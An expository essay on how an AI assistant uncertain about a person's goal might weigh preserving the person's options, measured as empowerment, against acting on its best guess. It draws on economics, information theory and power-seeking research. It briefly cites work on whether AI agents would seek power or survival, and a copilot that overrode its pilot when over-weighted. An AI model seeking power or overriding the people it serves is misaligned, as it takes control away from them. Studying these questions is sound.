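# Justifying the weight on empowerment when an assistant is uncertain about human goals

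## What does it mean to put weight on a person's empowerment?

An AI assistant usually has to act before it knows exactly what the person it serves wants. One common response is goal inference, in which the assistant estimates the person's goal from what they do or say and works towards that estimate. The alternative is option preservation, in which the assistant keeps many outcomes within the person's reach and lets the person choose. Designers who use this approach usually measure the person's options with empowerment, a quantity from information theory, and reward the assistant for raising it. That reward competes with the reward for getting people what they seem to want, so designers need a basis for deciding how much weight to give each.

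Suppose a person stands in a hallway before two locked doors, each leading to a different room. The person wants to be in one of the rooms, and once they enter either, they cannot get out again in the time that matters. A robot assistant has the keys but does not know which room the person wants. It can carry them through the door it judges more likely, which is quick but puts them in the wrong room if the guess is wrong. Or it can unlock both doors and let them walk, which is slower but leaves the choice to the person, who knows which room they want.

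The scenario combines two examples from *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to build assistants of this kind and test them on real users. In one, heavy objects fill a hallway, and a robot could either clear a path or carry the person past them. In the other, a robot operates several doors and is wrong about where the person wants to go.

### Goals, beliefs and menus

In this setting, a person's goal assigns a reward to each possible outcome. The reward is a number, higher for outcomes that suit the person better. Someone who wants to be in the left room might assign 1 to ending up there and 0 to ending up in the right room, minus a small amount for time spent walking. The person knows this goal, but the assistant doesn't and has to work with probabilities.

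The probabilities the assistant holds before observing the person are its prior, and those it holds afterwards are its posterior. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea which room the person wants and gives each a probability of 0.5. Then the person leans towards the left door. If people who want the left room lean left 80% of the time, and people who want the right room lean left 20% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the person wants the left room from 0.5 to 0.8. Carrying the person through the left door now has an estimated reward of 0.8, because it earns 1 if the person wants the left room and nothing otherwise.

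Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that a prior belongs to whoever is inferring the goal. It can represent a designer's ignorance about one person or how often each goal occurs in a population of users. Either way, the posterior can only be as good as the list of goals and the assumptions about how people behave. Du and colleagues name both as places where goal inference fails. If the person in the hallway wants to stay put and read the notice between the doors, an assistant that considers only "left" and "right" can't infer that goal.

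The menu is the set of outcomes the person can still choose from. If the assistant unlocks both doors, the menu contains two rooms, but if it carries the person into one of them, the menu contains only the room the assistant picked.

### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment for animals and robots that act on their own behalf. They had noticed that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money and good players of the board game Othello seek positions with many legal moves. They interpreted all three as striving for situations in which one could do many different things, and thought that moving towards such situations was a good rule of thumb for an agent that does not know what to do.

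A plain count of available actions would not capture this. An agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same result has no control over anything. Klyubin and colleagues therefore measured how strongly actions and results hang together, using mutual information. For an action *A* and a later state *S* it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the entropy of the later state, which measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about that state before seeing the action. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees the action. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If both doors are unlocked and the person is equally likely to take either, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about where the person will end up. Seeing the person reach for the left handle removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. If the assistant has already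 carried the person into a room, the outcome is already certain, so the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any pattern of actions could produce:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Engineers call this maximum channel capacity, the most information that a communication line can carry. Here the person's action is the message sent, and the resulting state of the world is the message received. When actions have predictable results, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, so four outcomes give 2 bits, two give 1 bit and one gives none. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) illustrates the 2-bit case with an agent on a grid that can step up, down, left or right. In a version by Klyubin and colleagues,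 the agent can also stand still, so it can reach five cells after one move and 13 after two, which give about 2.3 and 3.7 bits. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit, so going from one outcome to two adds as much as going from two to four.

Empowerment depends on how reliably a person's actions lead to particular outcomes, as well as on how many outcomes they can reach. Suppose each handle in the hallway opens the other door one time in ten. The person can still reach both rooms, but their empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If the handles open the wrong door half the time, it falls to zero, because the person's choice of handle no longer affects which room they enter.

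Whoever builds the model decides what counts as a different outcome. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right. The result is the same to someone who only looks at the page, but different to someone who also feels the hand move. In the hallway, the open doors are worth 1 bit if only the rooms count as outcomes, and 1.58 bits if staying put counts too. In an example from Du and colleagues, one of four doors is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four gives no more empowerment than opening two well-chosen ones.

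Two features of the measure cause most of the later problems. First, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress, its definition has no variable for what the person wants, so a door to a broom cupboard adds exactly as much as a door to the room the person has been looking for all day. Second, the maximum is only a way of scoring a situation, and the person doesn't have to act in the way that achieves it. A person who takes the left door nine times in ten produces 0.47 bits of mutual information between action and room, but their empowerment is still 1 bit.

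That lower figure is the person's effective empowerment, the mutual information for the way they actually behave. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiker on a summit with trails leading down on every side. The hiker has high empowerment because many trails are available, and high effective empowerment when their choices actually lead down different trails. Researchers often call both quantities "empowerment", but a result about one need not hold for the other.

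### The mixed objective

An assistant that cares about both the likely goal and the person's options can score each of its possible actions as

estimated reward + λ × empowerment,

where the empowerment is the person's, in the situation that the action leads to, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the empowerment weight. With λ at zero the assistant relies on its estimate alone. As λ grows, it gives up more and more estimated reward to keep the menu large. The hallway makes the trade easy to see. Carrying leaves the person with 0 bits and unlocking leaves them with 1, so λ is simply the bonus that unlocking receives over carrying.

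Du and colleagues used this form, but their reward term covers the parts of the task that don't depend on the person's particular goal, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions. In their general formulation, the assistant helps with the goal through the empowerment term. For a lunar-landing game in which an AI copilot shares the controls with a pilot, they tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 and kept 0.001 because it gave the best performance. When they set the coefficient too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept landing sites open but prevented the craft from landing.

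The number 0.001 has no meaning outside that game. To save computing time, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a stand-in, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated runs, so their coefficient converts units of spread into points in the game. A designer of a household robot or a writing assistant would have to run another search. That search would need a test in which somebody already knows the goal and can count successes, as the experimenters could count landings. An assistant in use has no such count, so an argument for how to set λ would be useful.

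Other designs avoid the weighted sum but still require a choice about how much empowerment should count. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to continue a programmer's text only while the continuation is predictable, and to stop where a real decision begins. They chose the numerical cut-off for "predictable" themselves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the reward term and has the assistant maximise only effective empowerment. An assistant in the hallway that maximised only ordinary empowerment would unlock both doors, however slow the walk and however obvious the person's goal. That amounts to setting λ to infinity, which needs justifying as much as any finite value does.

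### What a justification has to supply

Klyubin and colleagues sum up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", so it applies only when the choices are otherwise equal. If carrying and unlocking had the same estimated reward, any λ above zero would be enough to follow the advice. In the hallway they are not otherwise equal, because walking takes longer. The mixed objective gives up reward to gain bits of empowerment, and a rule for breaking ties doesn't determine how much reward to give up for each bit.

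It is not obvious that λ should be above zero. An assistant with good foresight could predict that, once both doors are open, the person will walk to the room they want. Its estimated reward for unlocking the doors would then already include the benefit of leaving the choice to the person, and a bonus for keeping options open would count that benefit twice. The bonus is useful only if the estimate leaves something out, whether because the assistant treats its best guess as certain, has an incomplete list of goals, or cannot predict what the person will do with the open doors. A justification has to identify the gap and show that empowerment is a reasonable way to fill it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment has no immediately obvious connection to performance on a later task, though researchers have long conjectured one. Ellis and colleagues describe the empowerment objective as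 a proxy for the person's reward function, so we need evidence that it tracks that function.

The designer must also choose the size of λ. Estimated reward is measured in units of reward and empowerment in bits, so λ is an amount of reward per bit. If the designer rescales rewards from 0–1 to 0–100, λ must grow a hundredfold to leave the assistant's choices unchanged. An argument that shows only that more options are better does not determine this amount. For the person in the hallway, it is the most delay, measured in lost reward, that the assistant may impose on them to keep the other door open.

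The assistant's knowledge also changes while it works. A fixed λ gives unlocking the same bonus whether the posterior is split evenly between the rooms or puts 99% on the left one. If the bonus is there because the assistant might be wrong, treating those cases alike looks like a mistake, and a justification should include a rule that ties λ to the posterior. Du and colleagues had no such rule. They found that empowerment was not the best method where an assistant could infer goals accurately, and they left combining empowerment with goal inference to future work.

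### Unknown goals and the value of freedom

People defend keeping options open on two grounds. One is that only the person knows what they want, so leaving the choice to them makes a good outcome more likely. The other is that freedom is valuable for its own sake, whatever its results. The economist Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, calls these the instrumental role of freedom and its intrinsic value, and illustrates the difference with a shopper's budget. On the purely instrumental view, which Sen finds throughout modern economics, a shopper would be exactly as well off if they lost everything they could afford except the goods they were going to buy anyway. Sen doubts that this view is complete. In the hallway example, it implies that the person loses nothing if an assistant knows for certain that they want the left room and locks the right door.

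The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the instrumental value of choice in his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, using the example of a restaurant menu. A diner generally does well to choose their own meal, because their response to the menu is a good predictor of what they will enjoy. Scanlon calls this value conditional, since it depends on the diner knowing the cuisine and being sober, and relative, since it depends on how reliable the other ways of choosing are. At an exotic restaurant with well-informed friends, the diner may eat better if a friend orders. The assistant that carries the person through a door is in the friend's position, and whether it should do so depends on how good its guess is compared with the person's own choice.

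Scanlon separates this from what he calls demonstrative value. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because his choice shows what he feels and remembers about her. He would not want to hand the task over even to someone who knew her tastes perfectly.

Writers on AI sometimes draw on both grounds at once. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from a duty to empower others, citing consequentialist, deontological and virtue-ethical defences of it. It also appeals to our ignorance of human goals, which change and which observers cannot reliably infer. The assistant it proposes forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goal, so it has no posterior that could raise or lower the weight on empowerment. That fits a duty to empower, which would hold even towards a person whose goals were obvious.

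The argument from uncertainty justifies λ, the weight on empowerment, on purely instrumental grounds. All of λ has to be justified by the chance that the assistant is wrong about what the person wants, and none of it by a duty to empower or the meaning of a gift. If that chance is zero, the argument gives no reason to unlock the second door.

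## Why can keeping options open stand in for an unknown goal?

If both doors in the hallway are open, the person walks to the room they want and the assistant never has to find out which one it was. To turn this into a calculation, the assistant can value a menu A at

V(A) = Σ p(g) × max over x in A of u_g(x).

The sum runs over every goal g the person might have, p(g) is the assistant's probability for that goal, and u_g(x) is the reward that outcome x brings to someone with that goal. For each goal, the assistant finds the best outcome on the menu, then averages the rewards from those outcomes, weighted by p(g).

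Ignoring walking time, if the person is equally likely to want either room, a menu with only the left room is worth 0.5. A menu with both rooms is worth 1, because the person can reach whichever room they want. Once the person has leaned left and the posterior for the left room has risen to 0.8, the left room alone is worth 0.8 and both rooms together are still worth 1. Opening the second door therefore adds 0.5 before the lean and 0.2 after it.

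The formula takes the maximum before the average because the person chooses after the goal is settled. An assistant that picks the room itself must choose one outcome for all goals, so it averages over the goals first and then takes the maximum. The average of the best rewards is never smaller than the best average reward, so under this formula leaving the choice to the person never lowers the expected reward. Adding an outcome to the menu never lowers the menu's value either, because the extra outcome may improve the best choice for some goals and cannot worsen it for any.

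### A taste for flexibility as uncertainty about taste

Economists had this formula long before anyone applied it to AI assistants. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who picks a menu now and one item from it later, and asked which rankings of menus could come from someone who maximises V. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of a diner who is unsure whether she will want salad or steak, and so prefers a restaurant that serves both.

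For a finite set of items, he found three conditions. First, the person must be able to compare any two menus and must never rank them in a circle. Second, every menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, which is the preference for flexibility in his title. Third, if adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them must still make no difference after other items have been added.

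The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose the diner doesn't care whether a restaurant with salad and steak also serves soup. Under the formula, this means that whatever her tastes turn out to be, she will like salad or steak at least as much as soup. That remains true if the restaurant adds fish to the menu, so adding soup as well still makes no difference to her.

Any ranking by V meets the three conditions. Kreps proved the converse, that any ranking which meets them is a ranking by V for some set of possible tastes. He deliberately left out a requirement of ordinary choice theory, that two menus combined are no better than the better of the two. Someone certain to want steak, for example, gains nothing when a steakhouse adds salads. But a diner who strictly prefers the combined menu to either menu alone behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

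When no two menus tie, we can construct the tastes by ranking the menus from worst to best and imagining, for each menu B, a future self who dislikes everything in B and is content with anything else. A menu disappoints this self only if everything on it is in B. The penalty for disappointing this self is 1/2 when B is the worst menu, 1/4 when it is the next worst, 1/8 for the one after, and so on. Of any two menus, the worse one incurs at least its own penalty. The better one incurs penalties only from menus that contain it, which all rank at least as high as it does, so these penalties add up to less than the worse menu's own penalty. The better menu therefore has the higher V.

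A diner who ranks salad alone below steak alone, and steak alone below both, thus gets one imagined self who dislikes salad with a penalty of 0.5 and another who dislikes steak with a penalty of 0.25. Raising the second penalty to 0.4 would produce the same ranking. Ahn and Sarver stress that menu rankings alone fix neither the probabilities nor the sizes of the rewards. A taste with probability 0.5 and a reward of 1 contributes as much to V as one with probability 0.1 and a reward of 5. They get a unique answer only by adding data on what the person later chooses from each menu. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* derives essentially the same result for a diner who knows her tastes but is unsure which dishes will still be available when she orders.

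In the hallway example, the assistant corresponds to the earlier self and the person to the later one. The assistant also reasons in the opposite direction from Kreps's theorem. It starts with uncertainty about the goal and concludes that a longer menu is worth at least as much, which requires only the simple arithmetic, not the theorem. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) extends the theory to actions whose resulting menu is uncertain, such as trying a key that may not fit.

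Kreps's theorem applies more directly to an assistant that ranks menus by counting outcomes and has no model of goals. Counting meets all three of his conditions, so this assistant behaves exactly like one that holds some set of beliefs about what the person wants, and in this sense keeping options open can stand in for an unknown goal.

One can also derive a rule of counting options without mentioning goals. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu rank menus by the freedom they offer. They assume that all menus with a single item offer equal freedom, that a choice between two items offers more freedom than one item alone, and that adding the same new item to two menus leaves their order unchanged. Together these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by their number of items, a principle they themselves call naive. Neither their result nor Kreps's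 determines how much an extra option is worth, because both concern only the order of menus. To calculate that, the assistant needs actual probabilities and rewards.

### Three diffuse priors and the price of a bit

There are several ways to define a diffuse prior, which favours no goal. If a person can reliably reach any of *n* outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

Suppose the person wants exactly one of N possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the one they want, and gets a reward of 1 for that outcome and 0 for any other. If the person can reach *n* of the outcomes, the wanted one is among them with probability *n*/N, so the expected reward is *n*/N. If the outcomes are eight rooms along a corridor, each unlocked door adds 1/8 to the expected reward.

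Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a measure of human power that also covers unreliable outcomes. In its simplest version, one takes the probability that a person who pursues a goal reaches it, adds up these probabilities for all N goals, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Under a uniform prior, the chance of success is the sum divided by N, so the measure equals log₂ N plus the base-2 logarithm of the chance of success. When the person is certain to reach *n* goals and cannot reach the others, the measure equals log₂ *n*, which is the person's empowerment. With this prior, empowerment therefore follows the logarithm of the expected reward, not the expected reward itself.

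A second prior lets every outcome have some value. Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A person with *n* outcomes to choose from takes the best of *n* draws. On average, *n* random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, with one gap above the highest point. The expected best reward is therefore 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.50 for one outcome and 0.89 for eight.

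The third prior draws the rewards from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail towards high values. Its scale *s* sets how widely rewards vary. The chance that one reward falls below a value *v* is exp(−e^(−v/s)), so the chance that all *n* independent rewards do is

exp(−n e^(−v/s)) = exp(−e^(−(v − s ln n)/s)).

This is the original curve shifted right by *s* ln *n*, so the expected best reward rises by the same amount. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* lists the general property that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is also a Gumbel variable with that scale.

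Mukoyama (2019), in *Discrete Choice with Random Utility*, proves a version that allows outcomes to have different estimated rewards. If the assistant estimates the reward of outcome *i* at Vᵢ, and its error is a Gumbel variable with mean zero and scale *s*, the expected best reward is *s* × ln Σ exp(Vᵢ/s). When every outcome has the same estimate V̄, this simplifies to V̄ + *s* ln *n*. Since ln *n* is about 0.69 × log₂ *n*, this is the estimated reward plus 0.69*s* for each bit of empowerment, which is the mixed objective with λ = 0.69*s*. The weight λ is therefore derived from a prior instead of found by trial and error.

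Transport researchers use the same quantity. Ben-Akiva and Lerman propose measuring a place's accessibility by the expected maximum utility a traveller gets from the options there, and they derive it for both Gumbel and normally distributed errors. Gumbel errors are popular in this field largely because they lead to simple formulas. That isn't evidence that the rewards people attach to rooms, or to ways of finishing a paragraph, follow a Gumbel distribution.

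| Outcomes on the menu | Empowerment | Expected reward if the person wants one of eight | Expected best of uniform rewards | Gain over a single outcome with Gumbel rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.69*s* |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.39*s* |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.08*s* |

All three priors rank the menus by size, as empowerment does, but they differ in how much value each additional bit adds. If the person wants exactly one of the eight outcomes, successive bits add 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. If rewards are uniform, they add about 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09. A constant λ requires every bit to add the same amount, which happens only with Gumbel rewards.

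The disagreement changes what the assistant should do. Suppose that in the corridor of eight rooms, each doubling of the number of unlocked doors causes a delay that lowers the person's reward by 0.15. With uniform rewards, the assistant should stop at two doors, since the first doubling adds 0.17 and the next only 0.13. If the person wants exactly one room, the first doubling adds less than 0.15, but unlocking all eight doors adds 0.875 and the delays subtract only 0.45, so the assistant should unlock them all. An assistant with a fixed λ values every doubling equally, so it unlocks all eight doors if λ is above 0.15 and only one if λ is below, and no value of λ makes it stop at two.

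Even under the Gumbel prior, λ depends on *s*, which empowerment does not measure. If the person hardly cares which room they end up in, *s* is close to zero and another door adds almost no value. The argument from uncertainty therefore supports favouring longer menus, but it does not support using the same λ for all menus and all people.

The ranking by size also depends on outcomes being predictable. Suppose the person wants one of three rooms. The assistant can unlock two doors that work perfectly, or it can unlock all three, but then each door leads to each of the wrong rooms 10% of the time. The two reliable doors give 1 bit of empowerment and a 67% chance of reaching the wanted room. The three unreliable doors give 0.66 bits but an 80% chance. Ji and colleagues found a similar reversal with normally distributed rewards, where the starting point with two clearly separate destinations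 had more empowerment but the one with three overlapping destinations had the higher expected best reward.

### From one choice to many

An assistant usually faces a series of choices, in which people pass through some places on the way to others and may be able to return or may get stuck. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) adapted the formula to such problems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They were studying whether AI agents with a wide range of goals would tend to seek power, but their measure, POWER, applies equally well to a person.

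It starts from the optimal value V*_R(s, γ). This is the most reward that someone in state *s* can collect over time if R gives the reward for each state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps away counts γ^t times its size. Averaging the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions gives the average optimal value, and POWER adjusts it in two ways:

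POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the person can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, so a person who received a reward of 1 at every later step would score 1. As in Kreps's formula, the maximum comes before the average, but the menu now consists of paths instead of single outcomes, and the person takes the best path for each reward function.

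Turner and colleagues work out three small cases with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which can be pictured as a person in a study and a garden. If the person is locked in the study, they receive its reward at every step, so their POWER is 1/2. If they can stay in either place, they choose the better one, and their POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. In the third case, they can visit the garden but must return to the study after one step. At odd steps they can have the better of the two places, worth 2/3 on average. At even steps they are in the study, worth 1/2 on average, whichever plan they follow. With discounting, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

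Standard empowerment is 1 bit whether the person can stay in the garden or has to leave it, because in both cases they can arrange to be in either place at any given later step. Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because it measures only where a person can be at one chosen moment, not what happens on the way. In one of their examples, its value depends on whether that moment is an odd or an even number of steps away. They suggest measuring influence over whole paths instead, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment that way. Over two steps, the person who can stay in the garden has four possible paths, or 2 bits, while the person who must leave it has three, or 1.58 bits.

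When the person can reach every state in one step and stay there, POWER equals the expected reward of the best state. For *n* states with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this is *n*/(*n* + 1), the same as for a single choice among *n* options.

POWER is an average, so an action that raises it can still be wrong for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a choice among three final states, while another leads more directly to two of them. The expected best of three uniform rewards is 3/4 and the expected best of two is 2/3, so the first action gives more POWER. But the best final state is one of the two for two-thirds of reward functions, so the more direct action is optimal for them. An assistant that keeps all three states open takes most of the people it might be serving on a detour to give the rest a larger benefit. POWER also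 depends on the distribution of rewards, and Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions give a dead end more POWER than any other state.

### What the argument assumes

The "max" in Kreps's formula assumes that the person picks whatever is best for their goal. Turner and colleagues note that, taken literally, this would give everyone the power to win the lottery, since some choice of ticket wins. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the plan a person would actually follow. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomical number of others. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, someone who can find all five states expects 5/6, someone who can find only the other three expects 3/4, and someone who acts at random expects 1/2. If every outcome is equally promising, a person who chooses at random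 gains nothing from having more options.

Counting outcomes also requires a prior that treats all of them alike. Without that premise, an extra option still can't reduce V, but its value depends on which option it is. For example, unlocking the door to the right room raises the person's empowerment by one bit however good the rooms look. By Mukoyama's formula, though, it adds 0.69*s* to V if the two rooms look equally good, and only 0.13*s* if the left room already looks better by 2*s*.

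The remaining premise is that an outcome's value does not depend on what else is on the menu. The reward u_g(x) depends only on the goal g and the outcome x, not on the menu A. Ahn and Sarver call the corresponding axiom consequentialism. Under this axiom, a person is indifferent between two menus if they lead her to make the same choices with the same probabilities. Like Sen's shopper, a diner then loses nothing when a restaurant drops a dish she would never have ordered.

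Ahn and Sarver exclude temptation and regret from their model by assuming that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. A diner who would prefer that the restaurant had no dessert trolley violates both this assumption and Kreps's second condition. V therefore cannot reproduce her ranking of menus with any set of possible tastes, whatever their probabilities.

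## How much depends on the choice of prior over goals?

A prior can treat all outcomes as equally likely only after someone has listed them, and there is usually more than one way to list them. Suppose an assistant has time to unlock only one of two doors. One leads to a small room and the other to a corridor. The assistant's map records the room as one position and the corridor as nine, one for each square metre of floor. If the person wants exactly one of the ten positions, and each is equally likely, the probability that it is in the corridor is 9/10. If the person instead wants either the room or the corridor, and each is equally likely, the probability that they want the corridor is 1/2.

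The choice of list affects what the assistant should do, even though the building and the person stay the same. If the list counts positions, the assistant should unlock the corridor even when this reduces the person's reward by up to 0.8, the difference between a 90% and a 10% chance of success. If it counts places, the assistant should accept no extra delay. A finer map with eighteen corridor positions would raise the corridor's probability to 18/19.

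Empowerment also depends on the map. If the person can walk to any position, the corridor door gives them log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the room door gives none. If only places count, neither door gives any. The prior with independent uniform rewards has the same weakness, since under it nine positions are worth 0.90 and one position is worth 0.50. Turner and colleagues call this prior the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that it builds in as few assumptions as possible about the rewards, but this holds only for a particular list of states, which somebody has to write.

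### Rescaling rewards when the map changes

Ji and colleagues address part of this problem in their theorem about empowerment and reward. They draw the reward of each state *s* from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution, a set of positive weights that add up to 1. One can read b(s) as the share of the world that state *s* represents, so a state with a smaller share gets a more variable reward.

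Their example starts with two states, each with a weight of 1/2 and therefore a reward variance of 2. If a person spends a share p₁ of their time in one state and p₂ in the other, their average reward has variance 2p₁² + 2p₂². If each state is then divided into two halves, each half has a weight of 1/4, a reward variance of 4, and half of the time spent in the original state. The two halves of the first state together contribute 2 × 4 × (p₁/2)² = 2p₁², the same as before, and the same holds for the second state. Dividing the states therefore leaves the distribution of the person's reward unchanged. If every state had a variance of 1 both before and after the division, dividing the states would have halved the variance of the person's reward.

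The designer still has to choose b. Suppose the room and the corridor each get a weight of 1/2, so each of the corridor's nine positions gets 1/18. The room's reward then has variance 2, and so does the average reward of someone who spends equal time at all nine positions. Ji and colleagues weight all states equally by default. With ten states, that gives the room's reward a variance of 10 and the average reward over the evenly walked corridor a variance of only 1.11. Equal weights stay equal in their example because both states split in the same way. When only the corridor splits, a designer who wants the choice of map to make no difference has to give up equal weights.

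The repair also requires the person to divide their time among the new positions in fixed proportions. If the person can choose where to stand, the finer map matters again. With nine corridor positions of variance 18, the expected reward of the best one is about 6.3, compared with zero for the room. With ninety positions, each has variance 180 and the expected reward of the best one is about 33. The corridor is the same length, but the prior now contains ninety unrelated rewards instead of nine.

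### Popular goals and near-duplicates

Even when everyone agrees on the list of possible outcomes, people's goals may be spread very unevenly over it. Suppose 60% of people want outcome 1 and 10% want each of outcomes 2 to 5. An assistant can secure outcome 1 or keep outcomes 2 to 5 open, but not both. Securing outcome 1 leaves the person with 0 bits of empowerment and gives 60% of people what they want. Keeping the other four open leaves 2 bits and gives 40% of people what they want.

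An assistant with a uniform prior over the five outcomes would predict success rates of 20% for securing outcome 1 and 80% for keeping the other four open, so it would choose the wrong action. An assistant that knows the real frequencies can still make the same mistake if it adds a bonus for empowerment, because the bonus doesn't depend on how many people want each option. This assistant scores securing outcome 1 at 0.6 and keeping the other four open at 0.4 + 2λ, so it chooses the action that fails more people whenever λ is above 0.1.

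Ji and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a person can choose among any number of places, so their empowerment can be arbitrarily high. But possible goals differ only in ways that this choice cannot affect. For instance, people might vary in how much they like being indoors, while every available place is an equally good indoor room. The ability to choose a room is then worth nothing, even though rewards vary as much in total as under a prior that favours no state.

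Near-duplicate options cause a related problem. A second door that leads to a distinguishable outcome adds a full bit of empowerment, however similar the two outcomes are. Its contribution to expected reward depends on the similarity. Suppose the rewards of two outcomes are normally distributed with the same mean, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ. The expected reward of the better one exceeds the mean by

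σ × √((1 − ρ)/π).

The second outcome is worth 0.56σ when the two rewards are unrelated (ρ = 0), 0.18σ when their correlation is 0.9, and only 0.06σ when it is 0.99. Empowerment rises by one bit in all three cases.

Ji and colleagues prove that this mismatch has no limit. They place many destinations inside a small ball and assume that reward changes no faster than distance. Two destinations in a ball of radius ε can differ in reward by at most 2ε, but the person's empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. For example, suppose a mat half a metre across has 1,024 marked spots, and moving a metre changes the person's reward by at most 0.02. Letting the person choose a spot gives them 10 bits of empowerment but improves their reward by at most 0.01. An assistant with λ = 0.05 would value those bits at 0.5. If the person could stand anywhere on the mat and the model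 distinguished every point, their empowerment would be infinite.

A designer can avoid this by grouping outcomes that people would value alike, but that requires knowing what people value, which a diffuse prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow works out what follows from taking a diffuse prior literally. Gallow considers whether an AI system with unknown desires would probably seek resources and try to survive, but the results apply equally to a person with unknown goals.

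Gallow assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, measuring how well it satisfies the agent's desires, and calls desires randomly sampled if these numbers meet three conditions: they all have the same expected value, each is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short by it, and they are independent, so learning some of them reveals nothing about the others. Popular goals can make the expected values unequal, and near-duplicate outcomes make the numbers dependent.

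Under these conditions, someone who faces two one-off actions with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either. For example, a person with random desires is as likely to want to be carried into the left room as the right. Keeping options open is an advantage only when the person can choose again later. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's different prize. If there are ten prizes and all rewards come from the same distribution, today's prize is the best only 10% of the time, so waiting is right for 90% of possible desires. Gallow accepts this simplest form of the argument for keeping options open.

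How strongly it applies again depends on how one describes the outcomes. In the hallway, if people care only about which room they end up in, unlocking both doors is never worse than carrying them to the left room, apart from the delay. But people can also care how they get there. There are then three possible outcomes: being carried to the left room, walking to the left room, and walking to the right room. If the rewards for these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is best for a third of possible goals, so a third of people would rather be carried. Gallow thinks descriptions of real decisions should include such differences, because real agents can care about them.

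The same reasoning raises a difficulty about delay. Gallow points out that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling an action costly assumes something about the agent's desires. In the hallway, the assistant subtracts reward for time spent walking. A fully diffuse prior would not justify this, because under it people are as likely to enjoy the wait as to dislike it. Any designer who weighs empowerment against delay is therefore using a prior that is informed about waiting but not about rooms. That may be sensible, since almost everybody dislikes waiting and tastes in rooms differ, but this justification relies on evidence about people.

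Random desires also favour reliable actions. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected reward of an action has a standard deviation of σ × √(Σ P(w)²), where P(w) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *w*. This is σ for an action whose outcome is certain and about 0.71σ for one with two equally likely outcomes. When there are three or more actions to choose from, a wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The diffuse prior agrees here with empowerment, which falls when door handles become unreliable.

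Gallow's last example is harder to accept as a guide to helping people. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent whose desires are drawn at random and who sticks to the best plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. The reward for death is drawn from the same distribution as the reward for any other outcome. Nobody believes that this describes the people an assistant serves, so a defender of the diffuse prior needs a reason to use it that does not depend on believing it.

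### Hedging without believing

The best reply is that a uniform prior can serve as a hedge. A designer may doubt that goals are evenly spread and still plan as if they were, because every other assumption could turn out badly wrong. On this view, the concern is how badly things go if the assistant misjudges the goal, so it doesn't matter that few people want to stand on a particular square metre of corridor.

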